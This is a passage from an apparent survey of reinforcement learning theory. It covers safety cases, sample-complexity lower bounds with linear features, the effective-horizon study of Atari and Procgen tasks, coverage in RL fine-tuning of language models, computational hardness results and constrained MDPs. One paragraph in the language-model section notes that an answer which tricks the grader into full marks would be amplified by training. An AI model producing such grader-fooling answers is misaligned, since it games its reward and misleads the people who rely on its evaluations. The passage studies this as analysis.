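A safety case can cover harms that nobody knows how to write as a cost function, and developers can revise it when an incident proves one of its claims wrong. But its strength depends on who checks it, and outsiders can check it only if they have access to the evidence, whereas anyone with the right training can check a proof. OpenAI's reviews may involve its internal Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Feakins and colleagues also find significant limitations in how alignment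 researchers have adapted safety cases from other industries.

In December, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed capability level. They would define these levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning can improve such reasoning, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could miss some of the models that most need a safety case. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, but it calculates its published perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify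 them.

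## Do real problems have the structure that the proofs assume?

Developers who scale up deep learning rely on a neural network to turn raw inputs into useful features. Theorists' proofs also assume useful features, such as the d numbers per state and action in a linear MDP. Several results since 2019 show that useful features alone are not enough for efficient learning. Small changes in the definition of "useful" can decide whether a problem takes thousands of episodes or billions.

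### A tree with one rewarding leaf

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) bases its examples on a binary tree. The learner starts at the root and turns left or right at every level until it reaches a leaf. One leaf has a reward of 1, and every other state has a reward of 0. A tree with 30 levels has 2²⁹ leaves, or about 537 million. An episode that ends at an empty leaf rules out only that leaf, so the search takes about 268 million episodes on average. Knowing the layout of the tree doesn't shorten the search, because the learner still doesn't know which leaf has the reward.

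Kakade's *Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensional Systems* contrasts this with supervised learning. Each episode in the tree gives the score of only one sequence of turns, whereas a single training set can be used to score every hypothesis. The number of examples needed in supervised learning grows with the natural logarithm of the number of hypotheses, which is about 20 for 2²⁹ hypotheses.

A hidden danger is as hard to find as a hidden reward. If only one leaf is harmful, an agent can complete 100 million safe episodes, each at a different leaf, and 81% of the leaves will still be unchecked.

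So far, the tree shows only that the worst case is hopeless. Du and colleagues then add features that represent the values well. At each level, the state on the path to the reward has an optimal value of 1, and the others have 0. Only d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another in d dimensions, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. Each state gets one of these as its feature vector. If the weights θ equal the feature vector of the state on the path, the linear function ⟨φ(s), θ⟩ is about 1 at that state and within a small error δ of 0 everywhere else.

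Du and colleagues prove that, even with such features, learning takes on the order of

$$\min\big\{2^H,\ e^{d\delta^2/16}\big\}$$

episodes. With 30 levels and δ = 0.1, the second term reaches 2³⁰ at about 33,000 features. The linear function is then far smaller than a table with a billion entries, but finding it still takes on the order of a billion episodes.

A policy that follows the function's highest values goes straight to the reward. But the function's weights depend on which path leads there, so the learner can't fit them until it has found the reward. The same features work whichever leaf has the reward, and random vectors can serve as those features. Du and colleagues conclude that almost every feature extractor makes this tree hard to learn, and suggest that the problem may arise in practice.

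One can reply that a trained network's features aren't random. The network learns them from data in which similar states tend to have similar outcomes, whereas in the tree the outcome at one leaf gives no information about the outcome at the next. The theorem doesn't refute this reply, but it shows that a proof of efficient learning must assume some regularity of this kind as well as a small approximation error.

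The tree doesn't contradict the guarantee for LSVI-UCB, which tolerates small departures from a linear MDP, because the two results measure error differently. Du and colleagues allow an error of δ in each transition probability, and with a billion possible next states, tiny errors can add up to a useless prediction. The LSVI-UCB guarantee requires the errors to be small in total, and the number of samples then stays polynomial in d and H instead of growing exponentially.

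### Exactly linear values

The tree becomes easy if the features represent the optimal values exactly. Wen and Van Roy (2013) gave a method for deterministic problems that takes suboptimal actions at most d times, however many episodes it plays. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that random rewards are enough to remove this guarantee. Even with a generative model, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with d or H.

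The examples in these proofs have exponentially many actions with nearly perpendicular features, and one of the actions is the best. Its advantage is large at the first step, but the learner would have to guess which action it is. The informative rewards come at the last step, when the advantage is exponentially small. If the advantage starts at 1 and shrinks tenfold at each of ten steps, it ends up at 10⁻¹⁰, and distinguishing that from noise of size 1 takes about 10²⁰ samples.

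Perhaps the difficulty arises because the best action's advantage over the second best vanishes. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) therefore constructs problems in which the best action always beats the second best by at least 1/24. With 4,000 features, the construction has about a million states and a million actions, each action named after a state.

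- An ordinary action leads to the state it is named after with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. Otherwise the learner falls into a terminal state where it can earn nothing more.
- One secret action leads straight to the terminal state but usually pays between 1/6 and 1/2 first.
- Before the last step, the only way to learn about the secret action is to try it, and a guess succeeds about once in a million times.
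- At the last step, the rewards of all actions reveal it, but the chance of surviving 20 moves to get there is at most 2⁻²⁰, again about one in a million.

With a generative model, the learner can skip directly to the last step. The rewards there are an exact linear function of the features, so the learner can find the secret action with about 4,000 well-chosen queries. Here, unlike in tabular problems, access to a generative model reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial.

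Neither result contradicts the guarantee for SimGolf, because both constructions have poor coverability. Both also depend on a huge number of actions, so they don't apply to a video game with 18 possible inputs, although they might apply to a system that treats a whole paragraph as one action.

### Slightly stronger assumptions

Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023) prove in *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs* that an online learner needs only polynomially many episodes, without resets or a simulator, if the features represent the values of every policy and not only the best one. Tian and colleagues combined this assumption with a safety budget.

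Such a problem doesn't have to be a linear MDP. Suppose a robot can reach a room through either of two corridors. The left one gives a reward of 1 at the entrance, and the right one gives a reward of 1 at the exit. Both choices have the same value under every policy, so they can share the same features. But their immediate rewards and next states differ, and no function of those features can represent the difference.

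Weisz and colleagues show that states like these, where the choice of action hardly matters, are the only obstacle. If the learner takes a fixed action in these states and adds up the rewards, the remaining problem is a linear MDP. The states to skip aren't known in advance, so their algorithm, SkippyEleanor, guesses them and follows an optimistic policy based on the guess. If the observed rewards differ from the predictions, it uses the difference to improve the guess. The theorem covers only the number of samples, and it is still unknown whether this class can also be learned in reasonable computing time.

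Kakade lists another sufficient condition, that the optimal values of both states and state-action pairs are linear. The table shows how close the possible and impossible cases are.

| What the features represent | Access | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal action values exactly, in a deterministic problem | Online | Polynomial |
| The same values with an error of order √(H/d) | Transitions known | Exponential |
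| Optimal action values exactly, with random outcomes | Generative model | Exponential |
| As above, and the best action leads by a constant gap | Generative model | Polynomial |
| As above, with the gap | Online | Exponential |
| Optimal action values and optimal state values exactly | Online | Polynomial |
| Every policy's action values exactly | Online | Polynomial |
| The optimal policy exactly, with a clear margin | Transitions known | Exponential |

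Du and colleagues note that, in the last case, the learner needs only a polynomial number of samples if it can copy demonstrations of the optimal policy. A developer who can't show that a task satisfies any of the favourable assumptions may therefore still succeed with a good starting policy.

### How small errors grow over the horizon

Features in real problems are never exact, so the learner's accuracy depends heavily on whether small errors grow as it works backwards from the last step. Suppose it measures a value at x = 1, draws a straight line through zero and that measurement, and uses the line to predict the value at x = 3. An error of 0.1 in the measurement becomes 0.3 in the prediction. With d features and well-chosen measurements, the error is multiplied by at most about √d.

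The prediction then becomes a target for the step before, where the error can grow again. Over H steps, the error can grow by a factor of (√d)^H. With d = H = 10, this factor is 100,000, so an initial error of 0.0001 could reach 10, the largest possible total reward.

Collecting more data reduces the initial error, but making it (√d)^H times smaller takes d^H times as many samples. This roughly explains the upper bound that Weisz and colleagues proved in 2020 for least-squares value iteration when only the optimal values are linear. The bound is about H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² queries for a final error of δ, or 10¹⁸ in the running example with δ = 0.1.

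Completeness prevents this growth by keeping every target linear, so the regression has no nonlinear error to magnify. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* calls error amplification perhaps the field's greatest challenge, but doubts that completeness holds even approximately in practice, citing a 2021 experimental study by Wang, Wu, Salakhutdinov and Kakade.

When every policy's values are within ε of linear, a planner with a simulator can limit its loss to about √d·ε, ignoring the dependence on the horizon, without needing exponentially many samples. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) proposed this more modest target in reply to Du and colleagues. Reducing the loss to order ε would again require exponentially many samples.

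For the tree with 33,000 features and an error of 0.1, √d·ε is about 18. The highest possible reward is 1, so a bound of 18 on the lost reward guarantees nothing. With an error of 0.0001, the bound would be only about 0.02.

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether learned features are accurate to well within 1/√d. For a network with 1,000 features in its last layer and rewards that total at most 1, the error must be far below 0.03. The theorems require this accuracy in every state, including states the learner has never visited, so an average error on test data can't establish it.

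### Testing the bounds on games

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) checked whether existing bounds predict which tasks deep reinforcement learning can solve. Calculating most of these bounds requires a complete list of states and transitions, so earlier comparisons had used small artificial problems. Their program explored every state of 155 deterministic tasks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection and 33 MiniGrid mazes. They limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps, partly to keep the lists manageable, but the largest tasks still had tens of millions of states.

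They ran PPO and DQN, which trains a network to estimate action values, for five million steps on each task. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117. Both explore mostly by acting at random, which would fail in the tree.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a reason for this success. Suppose the learner picks one action, then acts at random until the episode ends, and averages the total reward over many attempts. In 104 of the 155 tasks, always picking the action with the highest such average is optimal. PPO solved 77% of those 104 tasks but only 29% of the other 51.

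They turned this observation into an algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At each step of the episode, it does the following:

1. It tries every possible sequence of the next k actions and completes each one with random actions, m times.
2. It averages the total reward for each sequence.
3. It fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step.

With A actions and H steps per episode, the total number of steps it needs is

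$$H^2A^km = H^2A^{H_{\text{eff}}},\qquad H_{\text{eff}}=k+\log_A m.$$

The effective horizon H_eff is the smallest value of this sum for which GORP finds the optimal policy at least half the time. With three actions, k = 1 and m = 81, it is 5, and GORP needs about 600,000 steps in total for a problem with 50-step episodes. In the tree, random play almost never reaches the reward, so m must be very large and the effective horizon is about as long as the real one. If each correct action earns a point but the points are all awarded at the end, the effective horizon stays short because random completions still score higher on average after a better first action.

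Laidlaw and colleagues show that the effective horizon for the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway* is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million training steps, compared with 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

The table shows how well each bound predicted PPO's results. The median ratio is the typical factor between the bound and the number of steps PPO needed, and accuracy measures how well the bound predicted whether PPO would succeed at all.

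| Bound | Rank correlation | Median ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Time for random play to visit everything | 0.35 | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| Planning over a limited window | 0.69 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 75% |
| Optimistic exploration (S × A × H) | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

The effective horizon is clearly the best predictor for PPO. Always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time, so the worst-case bound adds almost nothing. The bound for optimistic exploration is the closest in size but ranks the tasks poorly, which makes sense because PPO doesn't explore optimistically. For DQN, the effective horizon is again 86% accurate, but two of the older bounds reach 85%.

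Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether the bounds could predict the effect of extra rewards that guide the learner. On 77 modified versions of the mazes, the correlation between the change predicted by the effective horizon bound and the actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The bound based on a limited planning window did worse for PPO (0.20) but better for DQN (0.70), so this test gives mixed support for the effective horizon.

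These experiments show that many popular benchmarks have a helpful structure, in which even random play reveals good actions. None of them tests whether values are linear in a few features. Game designers may have built in much of the structure they did find, since a game that gave beginners no signs of progress would have few players. Warehouses and hospitals aren't designed with this in mind, so they may lack that structure.

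The effective horizon also doesn't account for generalisation between similar states, which the case for linear MDPs depends on. Calculating it exactly requires the full list of states, which nobody has for a large problem, so for seven full-length Atari games Laidlaw and colleagues could only compare the algorithms' scores. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three more. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the idea to tasks that aren't deterministic.

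### What a pretrained language model adds

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token answers. Choosing tokens at random would never find a correct proof among them. But reinforcement learning starts from a base model pretrained on human text, which gives nearly all of these answers negligible probability.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much this head start matters. They count separately how many answers the learner must generate and how many of those need grading. The learner aims to maximise reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model π_ref. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability of each answer y to a prompt x by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's expected reward, and then rescales the results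 to add up to 1.

Their coverage coefficient compares this best policy π* with the base model:

$$C = \max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

Suppose one answer is correct and has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the base model gives the correct answer once in 10,000 tries. With β = 0.1, the multiplier e^(r/β) is about 22,000, and the best policy gives the correct answer 69% of the time. C is therefore about 6,900, roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model to see the correct one.

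The same arithmetic applies to an answer that tricks the grader into giving it full marks. If the base model produces it once in 10,000 tries, the policy that maximizes the training objective will produce it most of the time.

Foster and colleagues consider policies whose log-probabilities, relative to the base model, are linear in d features. Earlier work had shown that a learner can reach an error of ε in this class by grading about d²/ε² answers, however poor the coverage. But in the hardest cases, the learner must generate on the order of C answers unless it grades a large fraction of all possible ones. The proof uses a problem with one hidden rewarding answer, much like the leaf in the tree. The learner can sample the base model until that answer appears, or search through exponentially many settings of the weights.

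Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, achieves efficient grading with a number of generated answers that is polynomial in C:

1. It draws many pairs of answers from the base model and asks for grades only if the difference between the two features points in a direction it hasn't yet covered.
2. It fits a reward model to the graded pairs.
3. It draws more answers from the base model, keeps those with a high estimated reward more often, has some of them graded, and updates the reward model.

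Even with good coverage, the worst-case bound on the number of generated answers can be very large. With d = 10, β = ε = 0.1, rewards of at most 1 and C = 6,900, the bounds are about 10⁴ graded answers and 7 × 10¹³ generated ones, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The objective itself also limits novelty. If the base model gives the correct answer once in 10¹² tries, even the best policy at β = 0.1 gives it only about twice in 100 million tries. For the best policy to favour an answer this rare, β would have to be below about 0.036. The penalty can therefore keep a policy from finding new solutions even when the algorithm explores well.

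Rare solutions can also consist of common steps. If a proof has 40 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it writes the whole proof correctly about once in 10¹² attempts. Foster and colleagues prove that a learner that explores step by step can rely on coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers, provided that the best policy has a suitable linear form at every token. A good base model makes the search easier, but the theorem still depends on having the right features.

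### Measuring what the base model lacks

According to Foster and colleagues, several studies from 2024 found that pretrained models already cover good answers for tasks of interest. Researchers can test whether reinforcement learning goes beyond this coverage by comparing the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training.

The result depends heavily on k. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model solves it 60% of the time. The trained model will seem to have a new ability if each model gets only one attempt, but with 5,000 attempts the base model would have a more than 99% chance of solving the problem. Even 1,000 failures in a row don't prove that the base model can't solve it.

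Lucky guesses distort the comparison in the other direction. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 attempts. The test therefore needs tasks where a program can check the whole solution, such as formal proofs.

A better experiment would measure how the number of samples needed for learning depends on coverage. Researchers could save several versions of a base model during pretraining, estimate how often each one solves a given problem, and then train all of them with the same reinforcement learning method. For each version, they would count the answers generated and graded before the model solves the problem half the time.

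If halving the initial success rate doubles the number of generated answers, reinforcement learning is mainly amplifying solutions that the base model already had. If the number grows much more slowly, training must be using further structure, for example by building rare solutions from familiar steps. Success rates below about one in a million are hard to measure directly, so the hardest problems should have stages that researchers can test separately.

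The same experiment would work for a robot or a game, with an initial policy in place of the base model. Laidlaw and colleagues came close when they started PPO from pretrained policies on 82 of their tasks and found that the effective horizon predicted how much this helped. Testing the theorists' assumption would also require measuring how accurately the network's features represent the values of many different policies, and checking whether tasks with smaller errors take fewer samples.

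## Can the provable algorithms be computed?

The bounds in the last section limit the number of samples a learner needs, but not the time it spends computing between episodes. An algorithm may need only a thousand episodes and still take longer than the age of the universe to choose a policy for the second one. A problem has a statistical-computational gap if polynomially many samples are enough to solve it but no polynomial-time algorithm can. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as d³ for a problem of size d.

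### The search inside GOLF

GOLF, the optimistic algorithm for problems with a low Bellman eluder dimension, needs few samples. But before each episode it has to find the candidate value function f that predicts the most reward from the start, among all those that fit the data:

$$\max_f\ \max_a f_1(s_1,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss}_h(f_h,f_{h+1})\ \le\ \min_g\,\text{loss}_h(g,f_{h+1})+\beta\ \text{ for every step } h.$$

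Here loss_h(g, f_{h+1}) is the sum of (g(s,a) − r − max_a′ f_{h+1}(s′,a′))² over all recorded transitions at step h.

*Bellman Eluder Dimension* describes GOLF as an optimistic version of fitted Q-iteration, a classical method that works backwards and solves one regression per step, or ten regressions for a horizon of 10. GOLF can't solve the steps separately because optimism requires it to choose the functions for all ten together. Checking 2¹⁰⁰ candidates in turn, at a billion per second, would take about 40 trillion years. The number of candidates enters the sample bound only through its logarithm.

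The difficulty remains even with linear functions. Suppose an action leads to a state with two choices, and a weight θ gives them the values θ and −θ. The better choice is worth |θ|. A candidate fits the data if the value w it gives the first action is within 0.1 of |θ|. The candidates (w, θ) = (1, 1) and (1, −1) both fit, but the point halfway between them, (1, 0), is wrong by 1. With 30 such states, and w = 1 at each, the acceptable candidates form 2³⁰ separate regions. A search that moves in small steps can get stuck in any of them.

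### A logic puzzle in the form of an MDP

For one class of problems, it is very unlikely that anyone will find a cleverer search. In this class, the optimal values of both states and state-action pairs are linear in known features, which is one of the cases where polynomially many samples are enough. The transitions are deterministic and there are only two actions. Even so, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) proved in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can always find a policy within ¼ of the best unless NP = RP. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, and RP contains those that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly. Few computer scientists believe that the two are equal.

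The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in NP. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Kane and colleagues turn any formula with at most one solution into an MDP, at first with three actions:

1. Each state contains a value for every variable and the number of moves so far. At the start, all variables are false.
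2. If the current values violate a clause, each action flips one of the three variables in the first violated clause. The solution satisfies that clause, so at least one of the three variables has the wrong value, and flipping it brings the learner one step closer.
3. The episode ends at the solution or after H moves. It then has a reward of 1 with probability

$$\Big(1-\frac{l+D}{H+v}\Big)^r,$$

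where l is the number of moves, D the number of variables that still have the wrong value, v the number of variables and r a constant that the designer of the MDP chooses.

A player who always flips a wrong variable raises l by one and lowers D by one, so their sum doesn't change. The optimal value of every state is therefore this expression. It is a polynomial of degree r in the entries of the unknown solution, so it is linear in about 2v^r features. The features are the polynomial's coefficients, which anyone can calculate from the state, and the unknown weights are products of the solution's entries.

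With 100 variables and r = 4, the construction has a horizon of 10⁸ and d ≈ 2 × 10⁸ features. The best policy reaches the solution in at most 100 moves and almost certainly gets the reward. An episode that runs out of moves gets the reward with probability at most 10⁻²⁴. An algorithm that takes d² steps, or about 4 × 10¹⁶, will almost certainly never see a reward from such an episode, so it gets no useful signal about how close it came to the solution. With a larger r, the same holds for algorithms with a higher polynomial running time.

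Suppose a fast learning algorithm existed. Anyone with a formula could run it on this MDP, working out each transition from the clauses. They couldn't calculate the reward for episodes that run out of moves, because it depends on the solution, but setting that reward to zero would almost certainly not change the algorithm's output. Any good policy has to end at the solution, so the algorithm would solve the formula. For the version with two actions, Kane and colleagues split each three-way choice into two binary choices.

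The learner doesn't lack information here, since the available moves reveal the clauses. The difficulty is in finding values that satisfy all of them.

*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) later widened the gap by proving a lower bound on computing time that is exponential in the number of features and the horizon. The bound relies on the stronger assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, even for randomised algorithms.

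Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, asked whether it helps if the features represent the values of every policy in a family. For the family of all policies that pick the highest-scoring action under some linear scoring rule, they proved that finding a policy within 0.05 of the family's best is still NP-hard, even with a generative model. Fast algorithms with a generative model do exist if the features represent the values of all policies.

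### When prediction is easy but exploration is hard

Practitioners can object that training a neural network is also hard in the worst case, yet it usually works. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) therefore compared the difficulty of exploration with that of prediction in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*. They studied block MDPs, in which anyone who knows how to decode an observation can recover the hidden state from it, as the robot can recover its position from a camera image.

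In the simplest example, the hidden state is a single bit and an episode has two observations. The learner's action determines whether the bit flips between them. Each observation contains a copy of the bit, scrambled with a secret key and hidden in noise. Suppose decoding this part of the observation with the key gives the correct bit 51% of the time.

- In supervised learning, each observation comes with a label that gives the bit, say with 90% accuracy. Combining the observation with its label gives an equation about the key that is true 50.8% of the time.
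- In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the bit. The learner can only compare the two observations, each with its own noise, and the resulting equation is true only 50.02% of the time.

Cryptographers believe that finding a key from such equations becomes much harder as the equations' error rate approaches 50%. Under such an assumption, Golowich and colleagues prove that exploring all the hidden states can take longer than prediction by any polynomial factor. The full proof uses longer episodes because random actions explore a two-step problem well enough.

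They also prove that a learner can need exponential time even if it gets accurate predictions without having to compute them. The learner still has to choose what to predict, and it may be unable to choose anything useful without knowing the hidden states. This result assumes that certain encryption-like functions are secure.

A good prediction method is enough in three special cases: when a fixed dataset already covers what every policy would visit, when episodes have only one step, and when transitions are deterministic. Deep learning's success at prediction is therefore a reason for optimism about these cases, but less so about exploration in general.

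Theorists call such a subroutine an oracle, assume that it works, and count how often an algorithm uses it. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, looked for the weakest oracle that makes exploration in block MDPs tractable. Under a mild condition, that oracle predicts a number from a pair of observations, such as the probability that the robot turned left between two images. If the learner can reset to earlier observations, an oracle that predicts from a single observation is enough. Resets can therefore reduce computation as well as the number of samples needed. For low-rank MDPs, Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that the single-observation oracle is too weak even with resets.

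### Where fast algorithms exist

LSVI-UCB runs in polynomial time because it needs little more than linear regressions, but it assumes a linear MDP. Researchers have tried for years to get the same result assuming only linear Bellman completeness, the completeness condition for linear functions. This weaker condition also covers the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard model in control engineering.

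LSVI-UCB fails under this condition because its exploration bonus is not linear in the features. Adding the bonus to the estimated value may make the target for the previous step nonlinear too. The algorithms that need few samples avoid the bonus, but they search over a set of plausible value functions, as GOLF does.

In 2024 Golowich and Moitra found a fast algorithm for problems with very few actions. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of actions, and it needs a bound on the size of the weights. Wu and colleagues allowed many actions when transitions are deterministic, but their method has to optimise over all the feature vectors that any state and action can produce. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, removed that requirement. The starting state and the rewards can still be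 random. For each step of the episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks a direction in feature space that it has not yet reached and computes the policy that goes furthest in that direction.
2. It runs the policy several times. If the features often fall outside the directions it has already found, it keeps the policy and adds a new direction.
3. It stops when no policy finds anything new, which takes at most d additions.

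With deterministic transitions, these regressions contain no noise, so the algorithm can solve them exactly and errors don't build up from step to step. It then estimates the reward weights from data and plans with the estimates.

*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) made similar progress on problems in which every policy's values are linear. SkippyEleanor needs few samples for this class but possibly endless computation. Methods for this class record the total reward that follows an action. This total depends on the policy the learner followed afterwards, so the record becomes outdated when the policy changes. Earlier fast methods used a simulator to go back and measure again.

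Ke and colleagues' algorithm instead finds the last step in each episode at which it took an action it knew too little about, and records only the reward from there on. This record stays valid because the algorithm already knew enough about all the actions in every later state of that episode, and it never changes its choice in such states. The regret over T episodes is at most about √(d²H⁶T), so with d = H = 10, the bound on the average loss falls to 0.1 after about 10¹⁰ episodes. Transitions must again be deterministic. Ke and colleagues note that this is true of several standard benchmarks, where only the starting position is random.

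Polynomially many samples are enough for every problem in the table below, but fast algorithms exist only for some.

| Problem | Polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|
| Linear MDP | Yes |
| Linear Bellman completeness, deterministic transitions | Yes, since 2026 |
| Linear Bellman completeness, random transitions, few actions | Yes, since 2024, if the weights are bounded |
| Linear Bellman completeness, random transitions, many actions | Unknown |
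| Every policy's values linear, simulator with resets | Yes |
| Every policy's values linear, online, deterministic transitions | Yes, since 2026 |
| Every policy's values linear, online, random transitions | Unknown |
| Optimal state and action values linear | No, unless NP = RP |

### Independent parts and separate time scales

The hard examples may be unlike anything a robot would meet. Moitra, in *Reinforcement Learning without Intractable Oracles?*, makes this point about problems in which the learner can't see the full state. Planning in these problems is thought to be harder than any problem in NP, and a near-optimal policy may not have a short description. But in the hardest examples, the observations reveal nothing about the state. If they always reveal something, older observations soon stop mattering, so a planner can use a short window of recent ones and run in only slightly more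 than polynomial time.

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has suggested two other properties that might make real environments tractable. One is that they often consist of nearly independent parts. Twenty machines with ten states each have 10²⁰ joint states, but planning for each machine separately involves only 200 states in total. The other is that plans can often be divided by time scale. A manager who schedules next month's deliveries doesn't have to plan how each driver will steer.

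Kosoy sketches a formal language that builds large environments out of small MDPs, either by running them side by side or by nesting a fast one inside a slow one. The slow process depends only on how often, in the long run, the agent takes each action in each state of the fast one. The achievable frequencies form a region with flat faces, so linear programming can optimize over them. Planning then takes time polynomial in the length of the description, even if the number of states is exponential in that length.

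The result requires that the reward split in the same way as the environment and that the time scales be far enough apart. It also assumes that the planner already has the description. Kosoy leaves open how many samples a learner would need to discover that description, and whether the learner could do so in polynomial time.

### What a safety constraint adds

In a finite CMDP with known dynamics, a limit on expected cost hardly changes the planning problem. Write x(s,a) for the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The best policy within the budget solves

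$$\max_{x\ge 0}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(s',a)=\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,x(s,a),\qquad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le b.$$

For each state s′, the first constraint sets the visits to that state equal to the episodes that start there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. The objective and constraints are linear in x, so this is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The budget adds only one constraint. In the car example with a budget of 2, the solution is the random policy described earlier, with 2 slow actions when the engine is warm, and 5.6 slow and 2.4 fast actions when it is cool.

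A stricter budget makes planning harder. Suppose a robot can make any of three deliveries, each of which causes some wear, and the budget for wear is 6:

| Delivery | Reward | Wear |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

If the budget applies only to expected wear, the robot makes deliveries A and B and tosses a coin to decide whether to make C. Its expected reward is 12.5, but half the runs end with wear of 7, which is over the budget. If no run may exceed the budget, its best choice is A and B, for a reward of 11. Choosing the best set of deliveries under a strict limit is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. With 50 deliveries, there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets.

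McMahan and Zhu (2024) studied such limits, which they call anytime constraints because the running total of costs must stay within the budget at every step of every run. Their planner adds this total to the state and solves an ordinary MDP. This is fast if the costs are small whole numbers, since only a few totals are possible. If the costs have many digits, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially.

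Rounding solves this problem if a small excess is acceptable. With a budget of 10, episodes of 100 steps and an allowed excess of 0.1, a planner can round each cost down to a multiple of 0.001 and track only about 10,000 totals. Every policy within the budget stays within it after the costs are rounded down, so the policy the planner finds earns at least as much as the best of them. In 2025 McMahan extended this kind of guarantee to a broad class of constraints, including limits on the probability of exceeding a budget.

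With a single budget, the planner can stay within it by rounding the rewards instead and finding the lowest cost of reaching each total reward. In 2024 McMahan used this idea to find near-optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time. Finding the best such policy exactly is NP-hard even when the limit applies only to expected cost, because the robot can no longer toss a coin to decide on delivery C.

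Two strict budgets can make it hard to find any acceptable policy. Suppose two robots must share 50 jobs, and each may take on at most half the total wear. Finding an acceptable plan then means splitting 50 numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-hard in general. Unless P = NP, no fast planner can always find such a plan, but a fast planner can if each robot may go slightly over its budget. Strict feasibility therefore takes more computation here, just as it took more samples in learning.

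Uncertainty about the dynamics can also make the best policy hard to compute. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) required an explorer to keep a high enough chance of being able to return to its starting point, given what it believes about the environment. Finding the best policy that satisfies this condition is NP-hard. They replaced the condition with a stricter one that is easy to compute, so their explorer is safe but may miss places it could have visited safely.

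A strict budget also makes Kosoy's decomposition less useful. If 20 machines share a budget for expected cost, a planner can set a single penalty per unit of cost and then plan for each machine separately. Under an anytime constraint, each machine's best action depends on how much of the budget the others have used.

### Replacing an exact step with gradient descent

Practitioners rarely carry out the hard steps exactly. Instead, they train a neural network by gradient descent and use the solution it finds. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that regression with linear models is exact and takes little computation, while gradient descent on neural networks often works but has no worst-case guarantee. The survey recommends treating sample bounds as targets and assessing computation separately.

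Practitioners lose different things depending on which step they replace. If gradient descent fails to find the best policy, they lose reward. In GOLF, a failed search can also stop the learning. The algorithm may settle on a candidate that predicts a mediocre reward and then earn exactly that reward, so the data never rule the candidate out.

A failed search for the worst plausible model is more dangerous when the learner has to stay safe in every episode. Suppose the safety budget is 0.5, and a policy has a cost of about 0.2 under most plausible models but 0.6 under a few. Gradient search may stop at a model where the cost is 0.2, and the learner would then accept a policy that could exceed the budget. Checking a finite sample of models avoids the search, but a guarantee can require an enormous sample.

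With gradient descent, practitioners also can no longer conclude that no solution exists. If the search finds no policy within the budget, the designer can't tell whether the task is impossible or the search was poor, whereas with an exact planner the designer would know that the budget or the machine has to change.

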